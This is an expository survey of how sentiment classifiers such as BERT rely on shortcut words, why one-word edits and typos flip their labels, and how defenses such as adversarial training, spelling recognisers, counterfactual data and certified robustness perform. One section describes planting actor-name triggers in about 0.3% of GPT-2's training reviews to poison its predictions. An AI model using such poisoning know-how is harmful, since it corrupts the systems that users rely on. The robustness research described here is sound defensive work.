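Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive label. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't decide on that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation makes sense if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

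Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example "the pizza was amazing", in a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then correlate with positive labels, but it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the correct label unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

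Eisenstein puts this into a small model in which half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with criticism:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2.

With α at 0.4, 70% of the pizza reviews are positive. On a site whose users prefer sushi, α might be −0.4 and the share 30%, so a classifier that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would do badly there. "Delicious" would still be praise on both sites. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

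The most useful way to judge a one-word test is by whether the change preserves the review's opinion or reverses it. Swapping one dish, brand or director for another should not change the label, so a flip is an error. Replacing a word that expresses the opinion, such as "excellent", may correctly flip the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features that help determine the label but don't settle it alone, and holds that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Not" is an example of the second kind. A classifier that treated "not" as a sure sign of a complaint would be wrong about "not bad at all", but one that ignored the word would be worse.

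Whether a word is negative also depends on what is being reviewed. "Typo" appears on few lists of negative words, but in a review of an e-book it is a complaint.

### Shortcut words in film and product reviews

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to sort words into genuine cues and shortcuts automatically. They trained a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, using 10,662 sentences from film reviews and 20,232 from Amazon Kindle store reviews. In the film data, "Spielberg" had a large positive weight, and "Seagal", after the actor Steven Seagal, had a large negative weight, larger than that of "failure".

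To estimate a word's real effect, they removed it from each sentence that contained it and looked for the sentence with the most similar surrounding words. They measured similarity with an ordinary BERT. With positive labels as 1 and negative labels as −1, the word's score is

τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match)

over the N sentences with the word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" has a positive label, and its closest match, with "rare" for "refreshing", has a negative one, so this pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched a positive one with "under the direction of kevin", which contributes 0. Words that stay near 0 are probably shortcuts.

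Two people labelled the heavily weighted words by hand and agreed on about 96% of them. They judged 90 of 264 film words (34%) and 119 of 219 Kindle words (54%) to be shortcuts. The Kindle share is high, but it comes from one kind of product and a much simpler classifier than BERT.

Wang and Culotta fed τ and several measures of match quality into a second small classifier that predicts whether a word is a shortcut. Given one shortcut and one genuine word, it ranked them correctly about 78% of the time for film reviews and 66% for Kindle reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Rare words caused many of the mistakes because they appeared in too few sentences to provide good matches.

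*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) provides the closest evidence for BERT itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues ranked words by the attention weight they receive when BERT computes its summary vector, then looked for words that ranked high on one set of reviews and low on another. "Spielberg", for example, should matter only in film reviews, unlike "great", which should matter in all of them. On Amazon kitchen products, the top-ranked words included "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "thermometer". On Yelp, the likely shortcuts included "ambiance", and human annotators confirmed the list.

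Their last step replaced each suspect word with near-synonyms and measured how much accuracy fell. In a product review complaining about a container that let bread go stale, changing one "bread" to "loaf" flipped the label from negative to positive. In a favourable review of a TV remote, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" flipped the label from positive to negative. Neither change affects the customer's opinion, so both flips are errors.

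The flips are weaker evidence that BERT had learned "bread" and "iPhone" as shortcuts. The last step assumes that a flip after a synonym swap points to a shortcut, which is what the flips are supposed to show. Attention weights are also a rough guide to which words affect the output. In the Yelp test by Hsieh and colleagues, replacing the word that had the highest attention weight flipped far fewer labels than replacing the word whose removal changed the output most.

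### Changing the correlation

Testing the fourth premise requires an experiment on the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in IMDB reviews. They cut the reviews down to two sentences around an actor's name, then put one arbitrarily chosen actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. The planted names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%.

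They then trained GPT-2, an older language model that processes text from left to right, and tested it on about 10,000 other reviews. Each test review had three versions that differed only in the actor's name.

| Test reviews | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

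Swapping the name for the misleading one lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Because only the planted names differed between the versions, the experiment shows that a correlation in the training data can cause flips.

Real shortcuts rarely match one label every time, so Eshuijs and colleagues also let each name sometimes appear with the wrong label. In one setting, a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, or about 25 reviews, 20 with the expected label and 5 with the other, which gives a z of 3. Accuracy on reviews with the misleading name still fell by 4 points. A correlation too weak for the word-by-word test of Gardner and colleagues to flag can still affect predictions.

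Eshuijs and colleagues found that a few attention heads (the parallel units of self-attention) in the model's late layers gave extra weight to the planted names and pushed the output towards the matching label. Switching those heads off cut the average loss from about 30 points to 6. They conclude that the model in effect determines the label before it has processed the whole review.

It is unclear how far this applies to BERT. Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads the whole text at once. The GPT-2 model was also right on only 77% of the unaltered snippets, so it may have needed the names more than a stronger classifier would. There is a hint of a similar process in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which found that spurious correlations make unrelated words cluster together in a model's vector space.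 If the vector for "Cuisinart" ends up close to the vectors for words of praise, deleting the brand name would have some of the effect of deleting praise.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on 4,038 restaurant reviews, which included only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't. The model learned to predict "positive" whenever the ambiance came up. This rule has no exceptions in the training set, so a model can fit the data without learning anything else. The result illustrates a shortcut in restaurant reviews, but it doesn't measure how strong the shortcut on "ambiance" is in ordinary Yelp data.

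Wang and Culotta removed suspected shortcut words from their simple classifier. On sentences where the shortcuts pointed the wrong way, such as a negative film sentence with "Spielberg", its ranking score, the same measure as before, rose by up to 20 points for film and up to 30 for Kindle. On sentences where the shortcuts pointed the right way, the score fell by about 20 points, and because these sentences were more common, it also fell overall. Shortcuts raise accuracy on unaltered test reviews as long as those reviews resemble the training reviews, so a high score on Yelp or Amazon is no evidence that a classifier does not rely on them.

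Accuracy can fall sharply when people write test examples in which the usual patterns no longer hold. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports drops of 10% to 37% for a traditional classifier.

### Other explanations for the same flips

At least three things besides shortcuts can make one changed word flip a label.

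Many flips after typos happen because the tokenizer splits the misspelled word into pieces. When a typo breaks up "beautiful", the classifier loses evidence of praise, even if it has learned nothing false about the pieces. The same can happen when a synonym is rare enough for the tokenizer to split it. But splitting can't explain flips between common whole words, such as when changing "film" to "films" flipped the prediction of a BERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes.

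Some reviews flip because their scores were already close to the classifier's threshold. In one example from Morris and colleagues, changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" shifted the margin by only about 0.46, which almost any change could do. In another, changing "passable" to "presentable" shifted it by about 6.6, so that one word must have had a large effect of its own. Pope and Fern also noticed that when a classifier's label was wrong, a small change was often enough to correct it, as we would expect if many wrongly labeled reviews are close to the threshold.

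The last alternative explanation is that the altered texts are unnatural. Training doesn't directly constrain BERT's output on texts unlike any it has seen, so it can misjudge them without having learned a misleading cue. "Thisecrated" is an extreme case, but even the bread example contains "keep loaf I made fresh", which few customers would write. The drop in TextFooler's success under stricter thresholds is also consistent with this explanation.

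The explanations make different predictions, so tests can tell them apart. If a classifier uses a brand name as a shortcut, replacing it with an equally common and natural name should flip labels, and the direction of the flips should match the labels that the two names appeared with in training. Some confident predictions should also flip. The experiment with planted actors meets most of these conditions. The "iPhone" flip meets fewer, because nobody has published how often "iPhone" and "ipod" appeared with each label in that classifier's training reviews.

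Most published one-word flips come from searches that accept any word that changes the prediction, so they mix all of these causes. They are good evidence that a classifier is fragile, but weak evidence of which cause is responsible.

### Why almost any word can flip something

Shortcuts also fail to explain why so many words can flip labels. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the words in BERT's vocabulary can each flip the labels of at least one in eight of the MR sentences that BERT labels correctly. If a word flipped labels only because of its own correlation with a label, words with no such correlation should not flip any.

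Most words in MR can't have a detectable correlation with the label. The training set has about 9,000 sentences of 20 words, or 180,000 words in all. With a vocabulary of about 20,000, each word occurs nine times on average, and most occur far less often because common words take up much of the total. A word that occurred nine times, always in positive sentences, would have a z of only 3. BERT could have learned some associations from so few examples, as GPT-2 did with the planted names, but such random associations would be unlikely to let nearly every word flip so many sentences.

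Losing the old word is a more likely cause of a flip than gaining the new one. Suppose the review "The service was lovely" has a margin of 2, and replacing "lovely" with a blank lowers it to −0.1. Any new word that adds less than 0.1 then gives a negative label, even if that word never occurred in negative reviews. The flip shows that the prediction depended on "lovely", which is a reasonable sign of a positive review.

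The minimum of one sentence in eight also includes nonsense sentences and sentences whose label changed correctly. It supports the first premise, but it is almost no evidence of whether the words that reviews depend on are the wrong ones.

Correlation may matter more for the words that stand out above the floor. The top twenty or so can each flip about half the sentences, four times as many as the floor, so losing the old word can't fully explain those flips. In news texts, some of these words look like shortcuts. Putting "online" into business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology news. But on MR, most of the strongest words are negatives such as "never", which are at least partly fair cues.

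## Training classifiers to be less sensitive

The remedy depends on what causes the flips. If odd word combinations mislead a classifier, developers can train it on more of them. If typos break words into unfamiliar fragments, software can correct the spelling first. If the classifier relies on shortcuts, developers can change the reviews it learns from. They can also prove that certain edits can't change a label. Most of these remedies make a classifier either harder or easier to flip, so fixing overreaction can make underreaction worse, and vice versa.

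### Training on one-word edits

Xu and colleagues, who introduced κ and ρ, also proposed a remedy called SP-Defense. After ordinary fine-tuning, they keep training the classifier on both original sentences and copies that have one word changed but keep the original label. Their program makes three kinds of edit.

The simplest edit replaces a random word with a random entry from BERT's vocabulary. The second looks for the swap most likely to cause an error, choosing the one with the lowest estimated probability of the correct label. It uses the same gradient estimate as κ but starts from the original words instead of a blank, so it needs only one gradient computation per sentence instead of one per position. This matters because the program repeats the computation throughout training. The third edit inserts words that BERT's vocabulary may lack. It takes a word at least 2.7 times as frequent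 in reviews with the other label as in reviews with the correct label and puts it in a random position.

Half of each training batch gets the gradient-based edit. For each sentence in the other half, the program randomly applies one of the other two edits or leaves the sentence unchanged.

The table shows the results on MR. A2T is a 2021 program that generates misleading examples quickly enough to use during training.

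| Classifier | Extra training | Clean accuracy | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | SP-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| BERT | random edits only | 87.5% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| BERT | A2T | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| BERT | SP-Defense | 87.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 61.8% |
| DistilBERT | none | 85.9% | 85.6% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
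| DistilBERT | random edits only | 86.0% | 96.5% | 78.1% | 92.2% |
| DistilBERT | A2T | 85.0% | 85.1% | 73.4% | 88.8% |
| DistilBERT | SP-Defense | 85.1% | 99.8% | 79.6% | 73.4% |

SP-Defense cut the success rate of the one-word attack on BERT by about a third and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. It doubles the number of training steps but doesn't slow the finished classifier. Changing one word could still flip the classifier's prediction for about three in five test sentences.

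The improvement is much larger on training sentences than on test sentences. Since the average κ is one minus ρ, the average word could flip 13.6% of the training sentences before SP-Defense and 0.2% afterwards. On test sentences the figure fell by only about a quarter, from 22.8% to 16.9%. The extra training used 20,000 batches of 32 sentences, and MR has about 9,000 training sentences, so the classifier was trained on each one about 70 more times, usually with a different word changed. It could reduce its loss by memorising each sentence's label, which it would then still give after almost any one-word change. It has no memorised labels for new reviews, so the ρ of 83.1% on test sentences is the better guide to how sensitive it will be on customers' reviews.

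A ρ of 99.8% is also partly a bad sign, because it implies that only about one word in 500 can flip the classifier's label for the average sentence. The true share is somewhat higher, since the program that estimates ρ misses some flips, but many more words than that would turn "The soup was lovely" into a complaint. A classifier that keeps its label for nearly all of those words is not sensitive enough.

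The training method can encourage classifiers to ignore words that change a review's sentiment. Xu and colleagues keep the original label whatever the new word is, and they describe no check that the sentiment is unchanged. In a favourable review, the swap most likely to change the prediction will often introduce a word such as "awful", so the classifier may have to learn that "The soup was awful" is positive. Xu and colleagues didn't test the classifier on changes that reverse the opinion. The stable clean accuracy suggests that the training does little harm on ordinary reviews, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles reviews in which a single word decides the label.

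The results for DistilBERT are harder to interpret. SP-Attack succeeded about as often after SP-Defense as before (73.4% and 73.2%), although ρ on test sentences rose by seven points. The success rate before SP-Defense may be unusually low. It is the lowest against any untreated classifier in the study, and random edits and A2T both appear to have made DistilBERT much easier to attack. SP-Attack uses only fifty words, and it may have chosen poor ones for the untreated DistilBERT.

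Across four datasets, SP-Defense lowered SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT, but on the two film-review datasets the averages were only 22.5 and 6 points. The largest reductions, of 47 to 49 points, were on news texts, where one new word seldom changes the correct topic, so keeping the old label is usually correct. SP-Defense also reduced the success rate of attacks that can change several words in 20 of 24 comparisons.

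### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues left BERT unchanged and put a word recogniser in front of it to predict the intended word behind each typo. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. An LSTM then reads the sentence in both directions and uses the context to predict the correct word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews to which they had added misspellings.

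The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can pass any other word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word ("a"), or use a second recogniser, trained on IMDB reviews, that has a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

Pruthi and colleagues compared these options with a free spelling checker and with two ways of retraining BERT. One added randomly misspelled reviews to the training data. The other, adversarial training, repeatedly added misspelled reviews that had just fooled the classifier. The last two columns give accuracy after a search for the typos that reduce it most.

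| Protection for BERT | No typos | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

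Training on random typos was slightly worse than doing nothing, and adversarial training recovered about one point. Both classifiers had learned their training examples well but did poorly on typos in new words. BERT splits almost every misspelling into a different set of fragments, so learning that "beuatiful" is praise helps little with "dleightful". The recogniser performs the same task for every word, which is probably why its training carries over.

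In a test where every longer word had a typo, the word recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong when a second recogniser handled the words it didn't know, and 10.6% wrong when those words were replaced with the neutral word "a". BERT still did better with the neutral word, because turning every unknown word into "a" leaves fewer different inputs to try in a search for harmful changes. Sensitivity, the share of altered sentences that reach the classifier as distinct inputs, was 11.3% with the neutral word and 14.7% with the second recogniser.

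Protection also varied with the kind of typo. Accuracy stayed at 88.3% with swapped letters but fell to 81.1% with a missing letter and 78.0% with an extra one. Accuracy fell because missing and extra letters change the collection of letters the recogniser receives.

Using the neutral word lowers accuracy on clean film reviews by two points, and the drop could be larger on other text. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy on clean text fell from 89% to 84% because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names. Losing a rare word of praise would matter for sentiment, though losing the name of a dish rarely does. A company would therefore want to train the recogniser on its own reviews.

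*CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020) builds knowledge of spelling into the model instead. The model has a second channel that reads the text letter by letter, and it combines the two channels after every layer. In extra pre-training, Ma and colleagues misspelled 15% of the words and trained the letter channel to restore them. They then tested the model on deciding whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question, after putting one random typo in every word of four or more letters, about half of the text.

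| Model | Clean text | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT with extra pre-training on typos | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Word recogniser in front of BERT | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| CharBERT | 91.7% | 80.1% |

CharBERT was the most accurate on misspelled text and lost no accuracy on clean text. Most of the gain came from training it to restore misspelled words, since a version trained without that task scored only 68.3% on the misspelled text. The word recogniser lowered accuracy on clean text by 6.7 points here, compared with 0.5 points for the same setting on film reviews. Ma and colleagues reused the recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues trained, which probably covered film vocabulary better than the vocabulary of these questions.

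This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of one typo in a review, because the typos were far more numerous, nobody searched for the worst ones, and Ma and colleagues didn't test sentiment. CharBERT also needs five days of additional pre-training on two GPUs, whereas a recogniser works with an existing classifier.

### Training on reviews with the opinion reversed

The remedies described so far try to stop a classifier from reacting to word changes, whereas Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to make it react to the right words. They paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDB reviews so that the opposite label became correct, without any unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

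Adding the rewritten reviews to the training data removes shortcuts by balancing how often a word appears with each label. Suppose "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews. A worker who rewrites a negative review of a horror film to make it positive has no reason to change "horror", so the word appears in both versions, once with each label. Its share of positive labels is then 50%, and it no longer predicts sentiment. "Worst" remains a cue because the worker removes it from the positive version. A simple classifier trained only on the original reviews gave large weights to "horror", "romantic", "script" and "minutes". After training on both versions, these words were no longer among its strongest cues.

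The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different mixtures. Kaushik and colleagues reported Amazon and Yelp results only for the two mixtures of 3,414 reviews.

| Training reviews | Original IMDB test | Rewritten IMDB test | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% | – | – |
| 3,414 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| 1,707 originals and their rewritten versions | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 89.4% |
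| 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% | – | – |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewritten | 93.2% | 93.9% | – | – |

Training on rewritten reviews helped the classifier judge reviews with reversed opinions much more than training on extra originals did. Replacing half of the 3,414 originals with rewritten reviews raised accuracy on the rewritten test by nine points, while adding more than 15,000 originals raised it by two. After the replacement, accuracy on the original test fell by 1.7 points, a difference of eight of the 488 test reviews that could be chance. When Kaushik and colleagues added the rewritten reviews to the 19,000 originals, accuracy on the original test did not fall.

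Some of the gain on the rewritten test may come from the workers' writing style. BERT could classify reviews as original or rewritten with 77.3% accuracy, and the same group of workers wrote the training and test versions. The gains of 5.1 points on Amazon and 4.1 on Yelp are more convincing because nobody had edited those reviews.

Those gains matter most to someone who has only film reviews to train on. BERT reaches about 96% on Yelp Polarity after training on Yelp's own reviews, well above the 89.4% here, so a company with plenty of labelled reviews of its own doesn't need to transfer a classifier from film reviews. It might still want to train on rewritten reviews so that its classifier changes its prediction when the opinion in a review is reversed.

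Each rewrite took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Language models can now do much of this work. *SALAD* (2025) describes a method that finds the parts of speech a classifier's accuracy depends on most, then prompts a language model to reverse the label by changing only words in those categories.

The training by Kaushik and colleagues conflicts with SP-Defense because it teaches the classifier that changing a few words can reverse the label, while SP-Defense teaches it that changing one word never does. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test whether their classifier had become easier to flip with a synonym or a typo.

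### Retraining on edited restaurant and laptop reviews

Xing and colleagues applied the same idea to single aspects. They ran the training data through the program that had produced the ARTS test, so the classifiers also learned from sentences like "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries".

Their paper gives two figures for the largest improvement, 32.85% in the abstract and 35.37% in the introduction. The largest gain in the results table is actually 36.79 percentage points, from 24.73% to 61.52%, for a graph-based network without BERT on restaurant reviews. The 35.37 matches the gain of one BERT variant on laptop reviews, and the 32.85 matches nothing in the table. BERT itself gained 20.00 points on restaurant reviews and 14.73 on laptop reviews.

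The next table shows the all-or-nothing score on the restaurant part of ARTS. The last column is for classifiers trained on MAMS, a set of real restaurant sentences that each contain at least two aspects with different sentiments.

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Training on the program's edits | Training on MAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 54.8% | 74.8% | 62.8% |
| BERT-PT | 59.3% | 74.6% | 62.8% |
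| Sentence-only BERT | 10.9% | 45.8% | 13.0% |

The last row suggests that part of the improvement isn't real. Sentence-only BERT doesn't receive the target, so it can't learn to connect an opinion with the right aspect, yet its score quadrupled after training on the program's edits. It may have learned patterns in those edits instead. For instance, the program always adds opposite opinions at the end of a sentence, so a classifier can do well by ignoring the end.

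Training on MAMS raised sentence-only BERT's score by only two points and ordinary BERT's by eight. Eight points is probably closer to what BERT learned about aspects, and the other twelve may come partly from learning patterns in the program's edits. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider coverage of their edits. That could also contribute, since customers wrote the MAMS sentences, which don't contain every combination of opinions.

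Xing and colleagues don't report how the retrained classifiers did on the original test. Agha, Frasincar and colleagues measured performance on both original and altered tests in *Enhancing the Aspect Robustness Score of the HAABSA++ Model Using Adversarial Training* (2025). HAABSA++ first uses a hand-built list of facts about restaurants, such as which words are praise for food, and passes the undecided cases to a neural network. The network uses BERT's word vectors without fine-tuning BERT. Agha and colleagues built ARTS-style sets from the restaurant reviews of SemEval 2015 and 2016, and the network did better without the list.

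| Neural network alone | Original test | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, ordinary training | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| 2015, with edited sentences | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| 2016, ordinary training | 86.7% | 30.5% |
| 2016, with edited sentences | 83.3% | 70.9% |

The all-or-nothing score more than doubled in both years. On the original test, the classifier got three fewer of the 559 aspects right for 2015, which could easily be chance, and 21 fewer of the 623 for 2016. Accuracy also fell by 1.4 and 1.5 points for the full system with the list, so a small loss seems real. Agha and colleagues suggest that the added sentences made the training data less like the original test. Most ordinary restaurant opinions are positive and agree with each other, so a classifier that has learned to predict disagreement loses a helpful, if unreliable, basis for guessing.

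As in the study by Xing and colleagues, the same kind of program made both the training and test edits, so the gains would probably be smaller on new kinds of edit.

### Guarantees against listed synonyms

For each review it certifies, the method in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) guarantees that no combination of swaps from a fixed list of synonyms can change the label. A failed search for an edit that flips the label doesn't guarantee this, because the search may have missed one.

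One method gives each word in a review a pool of up to 100 related words, found by following chains of synonyms. It then makes 5,000 versions of the review by replacing each word with a random member of its pool. BERT labels every version, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

Suppose somebody changes "tasty" to "yummy", and the pools of the two words share 95 of their 100 members. In 95% of the draws, the word that lands in the review could equally have come from either pool. Changing the original word therefore moves the share of votes for any label by at most five points. For changes to several words, the limit is

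q = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)

where oᵢ is the smallest overlap between the pool of word i and the pool of any of its listed synonyms. With two labels, the review is safe if

share of votes for the correct label > 0.5 + q.

With one word whose overlap is 95%, q is 0.05, so the correct label needs more than 55% of the votes. With ten such words, q is 0.40 and the label needs more than 90%. With twenty, q is 0.64 and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

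The method works on long reviews because most overlaps are complete. If a chain of synonyms contains 100 words or fewer, all of them share the same pool, so swapping one for another does not change the pool. Larger pools cover longer chains. In a test on IMDB with a convolutional network, the method certified 65.6% of the reviews with pools of 20 words and 81.2% with pools of 100. With pools of 1,000, the random versions differed so much from the original that even accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

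Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of 1,250 IMDB reviews with BERT, meaning that the label was correct and guaranteed not to change under the word swaps covered. An ordinary BERT classified 91% correctly, but only 20.1% after a TextFooler attack. The guarantee holds even if every word is swapped at once, so it also covers single swaps. A guarantee against single swaps alone would cover at least as many reviews, because q would depend on only one overlap, but Ye and colleagues don't report that figure.

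The certificate has several limits:

- It applies to the majority vote over random versions. BERT's label for the review itself can still flip.
- It covers only pairs of words with a cosine of at least 0.8 in the counter-fitted vectors. TextFooler usually accepts looser pairs, and typos, inserted words and unrelated words are all outside the list.
- It is statistical. Ye and colleagues set the chance of wrongly certifying a review at 1%, which with 5,000 versions raises the required share of votes by about 2.3 points.
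- It doesn't check the list. If two listed "synonyms" differ in sentiment, the certificate guarantees a mistake.

In the test by Hsieh and colleagues, replacing a single word with a listed synonym also flipped BERT's classification of far fewer Yelp reviews than unrestricted replacement did.

Ye and colleagues certified 24.92% of Amazon reviews, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method. The task has five labels, one for each star rating, so it is much harder than separating positive from negative reviews. The result seems to come from the convolutional network rather than a BERT classifier, because the IMDB figure beside it is that network's score.

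Certifying a review requires 5,000 runs of the classifier, which would take 27 seconds at the 5.4 milliseconds per review that Sada and colleagues measured for DistilBERT.

### Newer and larger models

Developers could also replace BERT with RoBERTa, which is slightly less sensitive in most comparisons on reviews. Its ρ on MR test sentences is a little higher than BERT's, SP-Attack changes its predictions less often, and in the test by Rafiuddin and colleagues it correctly changed its prediction for more of the reversed opinions about an aspect. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* also finds RoBERTa less sensitive than BERT to attacks that change one to three words, though not on reviews. None of these gaps is large enough to solve the problem.

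DeBERTa did better still in that test, but on the restaurant part of ARTS it was no better than BERT. The two tests use different edits to measure related abilities, and neither includes synonyms or typos.

There appear to be no published results on how ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, handles small changes to reviews. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained it on altered examples and tested it on detecting AI-written text. The model handled simple letter changes almost perfectly, but after a mixture of word-level changes it caught only 53% of the AI-written texts at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Spelling changes and word changes seem to be separate problems for ModernBERT too, though sentiment classification may behave differently.

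The evidence for large language models is better. When Liang and colleagues attacked full Yelp and Amazon reviews in 2026, they changed the predictions of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 less than half as often as BERT's. *FLUKE* (2025) compares BERT with seven other models on sentiment analysis, using ordinary edits without searching for ones that change the prediction. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each kind of edit caused a failure. The last column is for edits that change how the text expresses sentiment.

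| Model | Spelling | Punctuation | Capital letters | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4% | 1% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-2 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| T5 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

BERT has the highest failure rate in the last column, and the two newest models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, have the lowest. But the margins of error are wide because each figure is based on about 100 texts. BERT's 19% could be anything from 12% to 28%, and GPT-5's 11% anything from 6% to 19%. Size and age don't fully explain the results. T5 did about as well as GPT-4o, a much newer and larger model, and Claude 3.5 failed more often than BERT on spelling, punctuation and capital letters. BERT failed so rarely on those three kinds of edit that a better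 model had little room to improve.

Researchers disagree about whether larger language models cope better with typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models kept more of their accuracy with up to 16 misspelled tokens, though they still lost some. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with typos modelled on real keyboards, and found noticeable losses in both small and large models. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help. The first study used only questions that each model had answered correctly without typos, so larger models faced a different and probably harder set than smaller ones. Both studies cover general tasks, so they don't show how much a larger model would help with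 misspelled restaurant reviews.
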